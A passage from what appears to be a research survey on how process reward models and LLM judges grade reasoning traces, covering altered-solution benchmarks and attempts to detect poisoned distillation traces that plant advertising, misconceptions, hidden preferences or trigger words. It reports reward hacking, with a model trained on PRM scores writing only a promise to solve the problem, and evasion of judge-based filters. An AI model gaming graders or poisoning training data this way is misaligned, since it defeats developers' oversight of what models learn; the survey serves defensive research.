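Benchmarks of natural errors show how often a grader fails but rarely why, because hard problems, long solutions and subtle errors tend to occur together. Researchers can separate these factors with a controlled test, in which they change one thing in a solution they know is sound and compare the grader's scores for the two versions. The score should fall if the change makes the solution wrong and stay the same if it affects only the wording.

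### What an altered solution looks like

The following example comes from a language model that Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained to write deceptive errors. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll shows a 2. Divided into four steps, the altered solution is:

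1. Two faces are odd and four are even, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.
2. After an odd roll the faces are 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, and the probability of a 2 is 2/6.
3. After an even roll the faces are 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the probability of a 2 is 1/6.
4. The average of the two probabilities is (2/6 + 1/6) ÷ 2 = 1/4.

Step 4 is wrong because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The correct calculation is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9. A grader that only checks the arithmetic will miss the error, since the sum in step 4 is right. A final-answer check would catch it here, but on a die with as many odd faces as even ones, the same unweighted averaging would give the right answer.

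Altered solutions are easy to label because the researchers know which step they changed. The original and altered versions also have the same topic and difficulty, and mostly the same style, so these can't explain a difference in score. However, a language model usually writes the changes, and its errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The researchers also decide how many errors of each kind to include. The share of altered steps that a grader catches is therefore a poor estimate of the share of errors it would catch in a real corpus, but these tests can show which kinds of error it tends to miss.

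### Which errors graders miss

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses PRM800K solutions that human annotators had marked as correct throughout. GPT-4o rewrote them to add flaws, with a separate prompt for each type. The benchmark contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which about two are wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and accepted just over 92% of the changes, so some labels are probably wrong.

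The benchmark's score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones:

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F_1^{\text{wrong}} + w_2 F_1^{\text{correct}}$$

Random guessing gets 50. The table gives scores for each type of change, from lowest to highest for the average PRM.

| Change to the solution | People | 14 PRMs (average) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Four proprietary judges (average) |
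|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an unnecessary step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| Argues in a circle | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Leaves out a necessary condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Uses a rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Contradicts another step | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 68.6 |
| Alters a statement subtly so that it still looks right | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 65.6 |
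| States something false | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| States something false with great confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| All categories | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The human scores come from three volunteers and a sample of 450 solutions. The best graders, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini graded only 394 solutions. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, below chance.

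The low scores on unnecessary steps matter little for a correctness filter. Such steps are usually true, and raw traces contain many of them. Missing conditions are the hardest real errors to detect. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scores only 60 on them, but at least 71 on every other type of real error. To catch a missing condition, a grader has to notice that something is absent, as with the partly justified claims that a judge accepted on Hard2Verify. Subtly altered statements are the next hardest for the proprietary judges, while PRMs seem to detect errors more easily when they are disguised by confident language than when they are disguised in other ways.

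For a few graders, Song and colleagues also report accuracy on wrong and correct steps separately. Converted into the measures used for filters, these are:

| Grader | Catch rate, steps | False-alarm rate, steps |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 13% | 5% |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 21% | 5% |
| ReasonEval-34B (PRM) | 48% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (judge) | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 58% | 17% |

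The first two PRMs pass nearly everything. GPT-4o is best at finding wrong steps, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the alterations. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM has contradictory results, scoring 65.1 in the main comparison and 36.2 in this one.

*PRMBench* also uses 165 correct solutions from QwQ to test whether a grader accepts different routes to an answer. GPT-4o scored 99.2 on these, so it passed nearly every step, even though it flagged 17% of the good steps in altered solutions. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms on sound solutions than its false-alarm rate per step would predict. The GPT-4o result supports one of the two explanations for this, that false alarms fall mainly on the good steps of flawed solutions.

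Some of the disagreements come from the labels. In one altered solution, a model had reduced a trigonometric expression to a product of two squared sines, and GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for a *sum* of sines. After six steps, the solution says that this doesn't help and gives the right answer, 1/8. The labels mark the whole detour as wrong, including the sum formula, which is a true identity. Math-Shepherd scored the steps of the detour and the remark that it doesn't help between 0.64 and 0.79, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the seven correct steps before them. Under the strict standard, these high scores are a serious error. Under the rule in *OPV*, which accepts a wrong branch that the trace later abandons, passing most of these steps would be defensible.

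Two of the PRMs in the benchmark, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, detected errors better the later they occurred, while the proprietary judges did about equally well at every position. This is mildly encouraging for longer texts, but the comparison stops at about step 11. The benchmark also has a second set of altered solutions in biology, chemistry and physics. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 75.5 on missing conditions in biology and 73.1 in chemistry, so its weakness on this type of error may be specific to mathematics.

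Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. The PRMs' ranking by best-of-eight accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by PRMScore, with an average rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd did slightly better than Qwen's 7B PRM at picking solutions (74.3% against 73.4%) but scored 18 points lower on altered steps. Best-of-N results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a PRM as a filter.

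One objection to *PRMBench* is that PRMs trained on PRM800K have seen many of the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such models out of its *PRMBench* comparison for this reason. The overlap is not enough to produce a good score, though, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B gets only 52.0. The graders in these tables date from early 2025 or before, but newer papers such as *GPRM* (2026) still use the benchmark. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) instead sorts its tests by reasoning pattern.

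### Rewording, wrong questions and false assumptions

*PRMBench* mainly tests whether graders react to harmful changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also tested harmless ones, using solutions from ProcessBench and two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. GPT-4o made the changes and checked that each had the intended effect, and the team inspected cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5. The trace score was the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen, matching how each model was trained.

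| Change | Mean change in score, Qwen | Mean change in score, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless* | | |
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Harmful* | | |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
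| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed nearly all scores by less than 0.1. This helps filtering, because a filter that depended on wording would favour some teachers' traces over others.

The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are less clear. According to the paper's main text, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's stayed high. The means in the table, taken from the paper's appendix, show a larger fall for Qwen. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Skywork's mean fall was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean, at most 15% of Skywork's scores could then have fallen by 0.8 or more. Until someone repeats the test, it is not safe to say which PRM better detects a mismatched question.

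The two accounts agree better on false assumptions. Qwen's scores mostly either fell by the full 1.0 or hardly changed. If those were the only two outcomes, an average fall of 0.78 would mean that Qwen missed the false assumption in about one trace in five. Skywork's scores changed only slightly.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the aggregation rules. A single bad step lowers the minimum, but the last score falls only if the PRM still gives a low score at the end because of the error. Some of the assumptions may also be harmless. In the paper's example, a solution about remainders includes an added, unjustified assumption that two numbers, a and b, are larger than 20. If no later step uses this assumption, the rest of the argument still holds, and a high last score is reasonable.

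Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Their results only partly support this. A PRM that measured only fluency would give a fluent solution the same score whether or not its numbers matched the question, but Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when they did not. The rewording test is little help either way, because the reworded solutions are all fluent. Removing the question provides better evidence for the claim. This lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07, so Qwen seems to grade a solution for internal consistency when it has no question to compare it with. Overall, the results fit graders that check some things well and others hardly at all, with different gaps in each model.

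These gaps matter more when a model is trained to maximise PRM scores. In a reinforcement-learning experiment with PRM scores as the only reward, a small model reached rewards above 0.9, according to the paper's summary, while solving fewer than 4% of its competition problems. When trained with Qwen's PRM, it ended up writing only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which contains nothing to mark as wrong. In a separate test, text optimised to raise PRM scores greatly inflated the scores that a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM gave to flawed solutions. It had little effect on the 7B Skywork model, and no effect on Qwen's PRM that carried over to new problems.

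### Added steps, new orders and confident phrases

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues made larger changes that should still leave a solution as correct or incorrect as before. Llama-3-70B wrote 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems, and the team had it plant an error in half of them. After removing unusable cases they had 4,687. They then altered the solutions in three ways:

- adding steps that restate earlier results, such as "Let me restate: a is now defined";
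- reordering steps that don't depend on each other;
- inserting phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%. The second column gives the correlation between the PRM's score before any changes and whether the final answer was right.

| PRM | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
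| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.40 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.41 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.10 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Confident phrases had the smallest effect on four of the five PRMs, which fits the *PRMBench* finding that confident wording does little to hide a false statement. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores correlated weakly with correctness even before the steps were altered. Added steps also lowered the correlation between Qwen's PRM scores and correctness from 0.43 to about 0.35.

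The effect of added steps follows from the aggregation rule, since Shihab and colleagues used the mean for every PRM. By their theorem on added steps, m new steps with mean score r̄′ change the mean r̄ of a k-step solution by m(r̄′ − r̄)/(k + m), so the score rises if and only if the new steps score higher than the existing average. Restatements often will, because repeating a result is hard to get wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the number of added steps that lifts a solution to a threshold θ:

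$$m = k\,\frac{\theta - \bar r}{\bar r' - \theta}$$

An 8-step solution with a mean score of 0.80 needs four added restatements, each scoring 0.95, to reach a threshold of 0.85. The same dilution hides one bad step in a long trace, and a teacher that often restates its results will produce it unintentionally. Since step scores can't exceed 1, only solutions with a mean below about 0.91 can rise by more than 10%, so most of the inflated solutions were not ones the PRM had already scored as near perfect.

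The theorem assumes that the original steps keep their scores. But a PRM's scores for later steps depend on the text before them, so added text can change those scores. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly after steps were added, although 22.4% of its scores rose by more than 10%.

Under the minimum rule, adding steps can't raise a score unless it changes the scores of the original steps. The 47.6% figure is therefore mainly a reason not to use the mean with Qwen's PRM. Zhang and colleagues, who built that PRM, recommend the minimum or the product for models with the same kind of labels, and Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum.

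*EST-PRM* is a single preprint, apparently unreplicated, and there are reasons to be cautious about its figures. Three annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had damaged the answer or the reasoning. The team removed the bad cases it found, but others probably remain among the unchecked solutions, and a PRM would be right to change its score for those. The paper also lists an 8-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, but Tiwari and colleagues name only 1.5B and 7B versions, as do Song and colleagues, and the Skywork model cards cited in Zheng's *StrictPRMBench* are for the same two sizes, so it is unclear which model produced the Skywork row.

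The paper's defences would be hard to use in a filter. The best of them takes the lower of the PRM's score and a small judge's score, then compares it with the PRM's score for the unaltered solution, which a developer screening somebody else's traces does not have. It detected 19% of the solutions with added steps and 34% of the reordered ones, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

### Training a PRM on altered steps

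Altered steps can also serve as training data. Juneja and colleagues train two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One, the generator, takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. The other, the PRM, has to decide whether the rewritten step is correct. The PRM gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets

- +1 for a wrong step that the PRM passes;
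- 0 for a wrong step that the PRM flags;
- −1 if the step is still correct.

A program without a language model determines whether the rewritten step is wrong. It compares the step with the original, checks equations and numbers, and rejects rewrites that are too similar or too different. If every rewritten step is wrong, the generator's average reward is one minus the PRM's catch rate, so the generator gets more reward for producing errors that the current PRM misses. As the PRM learns to catch those, the generator has to produce others. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps catching older errors.

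On the die problem, the generator's errors changed during training. After 500 iterations, it miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number on the die. After 3,000, it made the averaging error.

Juneja and colleagues tested PRMs by using them to guide four language models through problems from five benchmarks, with up to five attempts at each step. They report that their PRM raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM, ReST-MCTS, which learns from labels produced by a tree search. The individual results in the paper average about 2.3 points if every benchmark counts equally. The paper reports its largest gain, 5.3 points, on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, but the individual results show a gain of about 3 points there and about 5 on OlympiadBench. There was no gain on MATH500,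 which resembles the training data.

These results don't measure what share of incorrect steps the new PRM catches. The closest evidence is a comparison on part of the PRM800K test set, where it had the highest precision and recall of the methods tested. Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, and running the PRM takes no more compute than running any other of its size. All the training examples came from short reference solutions, so the results don't show how well the method would work on raw traces.

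Juneja and colleagues also found that their PRM still repeatedly passed steps that apply a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B had used the alternating series test to conclude that the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, although its signs alternate in ever longer blocks rather than term by term. In commenting on this error, the paper wrongly calls the series conditionally convergent. The series diverges because each block of equal signs adds or subtracts about 2.

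The other case concerned the function f(x) = x/(1 + x²) and three positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 3. The question was whether f(a) + f(b) + f(c) is always at most 3/2. The solution applied Jensen's inequality, which requires f to be concave, but f is concave only up to √3, and one of the numbers can be larger. The conclusion is still true because each term is at most 1/2, so the solution would also pass a final-answer check. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggles to write errors of this kind, which would have left the PRM with few examples to learn from.

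## Tests with manipulated training traces

Manipulated training traces need not contain an error, unlike most of the altered solutions in the previous section. Researchers have mixed such traces with ordinary ones and asked judges to identify the manipulated ones. The judges caught some crude alterations almost every time, but they either missed most of the subtler ones or also flagged a large share of the ordinary traces.

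### A judge that looks for inconsistencies

Foerster and colleagues designed an attack that changes only the reasoning, making it drift from the question asked to a related one. They used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge to screen the traces. In each call, they gave it the question, the trace and the answer, and asked whether the text had any logical inconsistencies or breaks in the flow of reasoning, without mentioning the manipulation. The judge replied with a yes or no and one sentence describing the flaw.

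The honest traces came from s1, a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning. The manipulated traces came in three sets, one on remainders of large products and two on programming puzzles. The judge read 210 traces of each kind. The last column of the table is the Youden index, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Traces | Share flagged | Youden index |
|---|---|---|
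| Honest (s1) | 43.9% | |
| Manipulated, remainders | 98.6% | 0.55 |
| Manipulated, intervals | 63.8% | 0.20 |
| Manipulated, subsequences | 66.8% | 0.23 |

Two of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of traces out of 210, so a few calls may have failed to return a verdict.

The judge's false-alarm rate was 43.9% because it had to look for breaks in the flow of the reasoning, and detours in unmanipulated traces also break the flow. Some of the flags were probably justified as criticism of the reasoning, but they count as false alarms because nobody had manipulated those traces. Foerster and colleagues argue that traces with detours or errors are still valuable for training.

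The judge did best on the remainder problems, where the two questions are plainly different. The programming puzzles are more alike, and solving one can be a legitimate step in solving another. For example, one puzzle asks how few numbers must be removed from a list so that the rest are in increasing order. The usual method is to find the longest increasing subsequence first. If the list has ten numbers and that subsequence has six, the answer is four. A judge therefore can't flag a trace just because it works on the subsequence problem, and has to check whether it returns to the original puzzle. The research team had the same difficulty when they used another DeepSeek model to classify their students' output, and they eventually inspected almost every trace by hand.

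They also tried to separate harmless inconsistencies from suspicious ones. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the one-sentence descriptions from 210 honest and 210 manipulated traces and had it group them by cause, hoping that the manipulation would form its own group. The largest group was "incorrect calculations or conclusions" (42). Other groups concerned longest increasing subsequences (35) and dynamic programming, a common programming technique (30). Only someone who already knew which puzzles the attacker had chosen could have picked out the relevant groups. The counts are also unreliable. Across all groups they add up to 331, but the two sets contain only about 230 flagged traces, so the judge either put some descriptions in several groups or miscounted.

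### A judge that allows for detours

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge that detours are normal. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tried this. The researchers worked advertising or a false idea into otherwise sound chemistry traces without changing the questions or the correct answers. The prompt for their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept much of the earlier wording but told it to look for irrelevant tangents as well as inconsistencies, and not to flag any branch that made sense to consider, even if a better approach existed. The judge also scored each trace's consistency from 1 to 10, which let the researchers vary the threshold.

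One test compared 100 manipulated traces with 100 clean ones. At a threshold that flagged 2% of the clean traces, the language-model judge caught 4% of the manipulated ones. At a threshold that flagged 14% of the clean traces, it caught 41% of the cruder manipulations, in which the planted passage stands apart from the rest of the trace, and 18% of those in which the passage blends in.

The difference between 18% and 14% is too small to show that the judge detected the subtler alteration. With 100 traces on each side, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so a judge that couldn't tell the subtler traces from clean ones would often produce a gap of this size. The 27-point gap for the cruder alteration is far larger than such a judge would be likely to produce.

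These rates seem to describe the harder of two cases, where the planted material is also about chemistry. When the material was about online privacy, the judge gave the subtler traces lower scores too. This makes sense because a passage on privacy is irrelevant to a chemistry problem. A passage on chemistry may look like a reasonable branch, in which case the exemption for honest detours also covers it.

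The clean traces covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles, while all the manipulated ones were on organic chemistry. If Gemini tends to score chemistry traces higher or lower than traces on other subjects, part of the measured difference, or lack of one, comes from the subject rather than the manipulation. Clean chemistry traces would have made a better comparison.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Catching 15% of the manipulated traces meant flagging 18% of the clean ones, so discarding traces at random would have done slightly better.

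### What the filters would leave in a corpus

The base-rate formula shows what these rates mean for a corpus of 100,000 traces, of which 1% are manipulated.

| Judge and alteration | Manipulated traces removed (of 1,000) | Clean traces removed (of 99,000) | Manipulated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strictest limit on false alarms | 40 | 1,980 | 0.98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, subtler alteration | 180 | 13,860 | 0.95% |
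| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cruder alteration | 410 | 13,860 | 0.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, intervals | 638 | 43,461 | 0.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1, remainders | 986 | 43,461 | 0.03% |

With the subtler alteration, the filter discards 77 clean traces for every manipulated one it removes and lowers the ratio of manipulated to clean traces by only about 5%.

Sending the flagged traces to human reviewers would keep the clean ones from being discarded, but the reviewers would have to read 14,040 traces to find the 180 manipulated ones. They would also need to recognise a manipulation that nobody had described to them.

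The filter nearly solves the problem only in the last row of the table, and it does so by removing 44% of the corpus. A developer with many more traces than the student needs might accept that loss. But the 98.6% catch rate behind this result applies to one conspicuous alteration, and a developer cannot know in advance that an attacker will use it.

### A judge that knows what to look for

A developer who suspects a particular manipulation can describe it to the judge. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, though on short replies to everyday requests instead of long reasoning traces. For example, the teacher model replies "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. The manipulated replies come from a teacher with a hidden liking for a person, a religion or a country, and student models trained on them pick up the liking even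 though the replies don't openly express it.

GPT-5.1-mini was the judge in both versions of the test. The uninformed judge first looked through 1,000 replies for suspicious themes, then flagged the replies that matched them. The informed judge got a full description of the attack, including what the bias favored, the method, the teacher model's name and some examples of openly biased replies.

| Teacher's hidden liking | Flagged by uninformed judge | Flagged by informed judge |
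|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of the replies in a clean dataset, more than in any of the manipulated ones, so its flags could not distinguish manipulated data from clean data. The informed judge found more, some of it relevant. From the United Kingdom set, it removed a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a shopping list that included "bin liners", both noticeably British. It also removed a reply that correctly named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*, although any teacher model could have written it.

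The rates are low partly because the researchers had already used the same judge model to remove replies in which it could detect the liking, so the test covers only what it had missed the first time. The test is realistic because an attacker has access to the same commercial judges, but the rates would probably be higher for manipulated data that nobody had screened.

A single reply may also contain very little evidence of manipulation. The team trained a small classifier on labelled replies from the four manipulated sets and a clean one. The classifier assigned about 30% of replies to the right set, compared with 20% for guessing. A larger classifier might do better. But if the liking shows mainly in word choices spread over thousands of replies, a filter that reads one reply at a time will find little evidence of it.

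It isn't clear how far this applies to reasoning traces. A long trace gives a judge more text to examine, but it also gives the teacher's liking more places to show up. Draganov and colleagues found that open-ended requests passed on the liking more strongly than requests with only a few reasonable answers. The problem constrains much of the text in a mathematical trace, so even a long trace may resemble an answer to the second kind of request.

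The same approach worked very well on cruder data. In one test set, the manipulated replies contained an out-of-place trigger word. The uninformed judge caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 6%, and the replies it wrongly flagged lacked the trigger word but were objectionable anyway. Two published datasets were designed to change a student's behaviour well beyond their apparent topic. The informed judge caught every manipulated reply in both, with almost no false alarms.

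In another test, the researchers mixed 1,035 replies that contained a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary ones. A GPT-5 judge that had the key to the code separated them without a mistake. A judge can therefore be an excellent filter if each manipulated item contains a recognisable sign and the judge has been told what it looks like. The subtler manipulations met neither condition.

### Traces altered to hinder copying

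If a teacher model's owner alters its traces in ways that are easy to detect, a developer who wants to copy the model can drop those traces or request new ones. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) therefore designed TARS to make its changes hard to detect. It deletes sentences that guide the reasoning, such as plans and self-checks, from a finished trace and leaves the answer unchanged. They compared it with Antidistillation Sampling (ADS), an earlier method that changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes.

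One of their detectors was a judge, the small model Qwen3 8B, which rated the writing for coherence, fluency and completeness of thought but didn't classify traces as altered or unaltered. The table covers traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of mathematics problems. TARS deleted up to 5 sentences at its lightest setting and up to 30 at its heaviest.

| Measure | Clean | TARS, lightest to heaviest | ADS, lightest to heaviest |
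|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating, MATH | 4.62 | 4.34 to 2.56 | 4.44 to 2.97 |
| Judge's rating, GSM8K | 4.89 | 4.68 to 1.06 | 3.04 to 1.35 |
| Right final answers, MATH | 54.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% to 40.2% |
| Right final answers, GSM8K | 88.9% | 88.9% | 38.6% to 11.4% |

The share of altered traces a filter would catch can't be calculated from average ratings alone, because it depends on how much the ratings of individual clean and altered traces overlap. The lightest TARS setting on MATH lowered the average rating by 0.28, which could easily be lost in the normal variation between traces, whereas most traces in a group that averages 1.06 must look broken. Deleting more sentences also harmed the student more, so the settings that are hardest to notice protect the teacher least.

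The methods rank differently on other measures. On MATH, TARS raised the perplexity of the traces to between 1.24 and 2.75 times that of clean ones, because deleting sentences leaves abrupt transitions. ADS raised it by at most 7%. A perplexity filter would therefore detect TARS more easily than ADS, although the TARS traces stayed much closer to the originals in wording. Similar wording matters to a person reading the trace, but a developer who receives only the altered version cannot compare it with the original.

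Simple checks can filter out many ADS traces without a judge. On GSM8K, even the lightest ADS setting reduced the share of correct answers from 88.9% to 38.6%, so a final-answer check would discard most of the altered traces. Hartman and colleagues also found that ADS traces contained about 600 repeated tokens on average, which a short program can detect, and that about 59% of their text was meaningless. TARS never changes the answer, so a final-answer check removes no more traces than it would have without TARS.

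TARS traces tend to be shorter than clean ones, so a developer might counter them by asking the teacher each question four times and keeping the longest response. In tests of this countermeasure, TARS remained largely effective, and in some cases the student did even worse.

They did not ask a judge to check the steps for correctness, and such a judge might do better than the quality ratings suggest. In the tiling trace, the model first calculates an area of 20 square metres, then writes "Wait, that's the perimeter" and gets 24. If someone deletes that remark, the trace contains two different areas with no explanation, so even a judge that follows the lenient rule in *OPV* has good reason to flag it. But if the deleted sentence is a plan, such as a remark that the area has to come first, every remaining step is still correct and a judge of correctness should pass the trace.

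### The missing tests of process reward models

All of these graders are prompted judges, and the other detectors are statistical filters or classifiers. None of the four studies reports testing a PRM. The best available guide to how PRMs would perform on manipulated traces is their performance on the altered steps in the previous section.

PRMs would probably pass most planted material that is true but irrelevant. On *PRMBench*, they were hardly better than chance at recognising unnecessary steps, and advertising inside a sound chemistry trace is such a step. The advertising also leaves the probability of reaching the right answer about the same, so Monte Carlo labels would not train a PRM to score it lower.

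PRMs might do better on reasoning that drifts to another question. Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs, and both gave lower scores on average to solutions paired with the wrong question, but in those tests the whole solution belonged to another problem. A trace that starts on the right question and drifts later is probably harder to recognise, because the PRM's input for each later step includes the sound beginning.

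### Whether the manipulation reaches the student's answers

Missing a manipulated trace matters less if the trace has little effect on the student, and Foerster and colleagues found a limited effect on final answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on s1 plus varying numbers of manipulated traces, then tested it on 400 problems of the kinds they had targeted. When about 17% of the training traces were manipulated, the student's reasoning drifted to another question in 64% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 14%. With about 3% manipulated, neither the reasoning nor the answers drifted. Across all variations of the attack that left the training answers clean, at most about 19% of the student's answers were affected.

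In 17 of 680 responses, the student openly discussed the mismatch between the question and its reasoning. Much more often, it ignored the mismatch and answered the original question. The researchers suggest that it learned to do this from the training data, where every manipulated trace was followed by a correct answer to the original question. Disregarding its reasoning protects the student's answers, but also gives users and developers less reason to trust the reasoning it displays.

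Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces, 10 of which were manipulated to promote an invented chemistry textbook. The fine-tuned model recommended the book in 79% of its answers to questions about chemistry study materials, and never on other topics. When the manipulated chemistry traces promoted a privacy service instead, the model recommended it in 69% of its answers about online privacy, a subject the training set didn't otherwise cover.

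False ideas were harder to pass on. A misconception about chemistry appeared in 43% of the relevant answers, and one about online privacy in 22%. The student had presumably learned the correct facts in its original training, and these competed with the planted misconceptions. It had no prior knowledge that conflicted with a recommendation for a nonexistent book.

The difference between the two studies may come from what else was in the training data. In the first, every manipulated trace came with a correct answer to the kind of problem the attack targeted. In the second, the attack targeted questions that were absent from the training set, so no clean examples counteracted it. Ordinary tests of the trained student wouldn't reveal the problem either. After training on the traces that promoted the privacy service, its MATH-500 score rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, because the traces still taught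 useful reasoning.

Since manipulating 1% of the traces was enough to produce these effects, a filter that lowers the manipulated share to 0.95% would probably prevent very little. Draganov and colleagues tested the effect of filtering directly for their short replies. They trained GPT-4.1 on each manipulated set after the informed judge had filtered it, and separately on the same set after removing a random 10%. They then asked the student to name its favourite religion, leader or country, using 50 different wordings.

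| Hidden liking | Named after random removal | Named after informed judge | Named after rewording every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions per test, differences of a few points mean little. The judge may have weakened the liking for Reagan and Stalin, but it made no clear difference to the other two. Having another model reword every reply lowered the measured liking for all four and did not require identifying the manipulated replies. The liking still usually remained strong.

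## What filtering does to the trained student

The most direct test of a filter is to train one student on filtered traces and another on unfiltered ones, then compare their scores. The difference doesn't depend only on the quality of the reasoning, because filtering also shrinks the training set and tends to remove more traces on hard problems, where errors and false alarms are both more common. A fair control is therefore a random sample of the unfiltered traces, matched in size and problem difficulty. Most published comparisons match the size, but few match the difficulty.

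### Verified and unverified versions of one dataset

Guha and colleagues tested the final-answer check on the 114,000-entry OpenThoughts set. They trained students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on verified and unverified versions of the set. The first column of scores is an average over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Training set | All eight | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
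| 7B | Unverified | 45.0 | 64.6 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| 7B | Verified | 41.9 | 62.0 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| 32B | Unverified | 62.1 | 81.4 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| 32B | Verified | 64.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 63.7 |

Verification lowered the 7B student's average by 3.1 points and raised the 32B student's by 2.4. Guha and colleagues conclude only that verification may hurt the smaller model and help the larger one, and they don't explain the reversal. Both differences are several times the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points. But each row seems to be a single trained model. If so, the standard errors leave out the variation between training runs.

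The science scores make it harder to credit verification itself. The team verified the mathematics, code and puzzle traces but not the science ones, yet both students' scores changed most in science. Removing wrong mathematics traces might have affected science indirectly, or the change might be noise from training. The paper doesn't give the size of the unverified set or report any matching for difficulty, so differences in size or difficulty could also explain part of the change.

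Two smaller tests suggest that a more reliable check doesn't necessarily produce a better student. One removed the proof problems, because a final-answer check can't assess a proof. The 7B student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. The paper calls this a 5.6-point loss, but its figures give 2.5. The set without proofs was also smaller, by an unstated amount.

In the other test, the team replaced the language model that extracted final answers with Math-Verify, a rule-based tool. This kept 83,000 traces instead of 114,000. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the student trained on the smaller set scored 82.2 instead of 89.0 when Math-Verify did the grading, and 55.0 instead of 84.4 with the benchmark's default grader. The 27-point gap between its two scores probably arose because the filter had selected for the format of answers as well as their correctness, so the student learned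 to write answers in a form that only Math-Verify could read.

### Filtering answers at equal size

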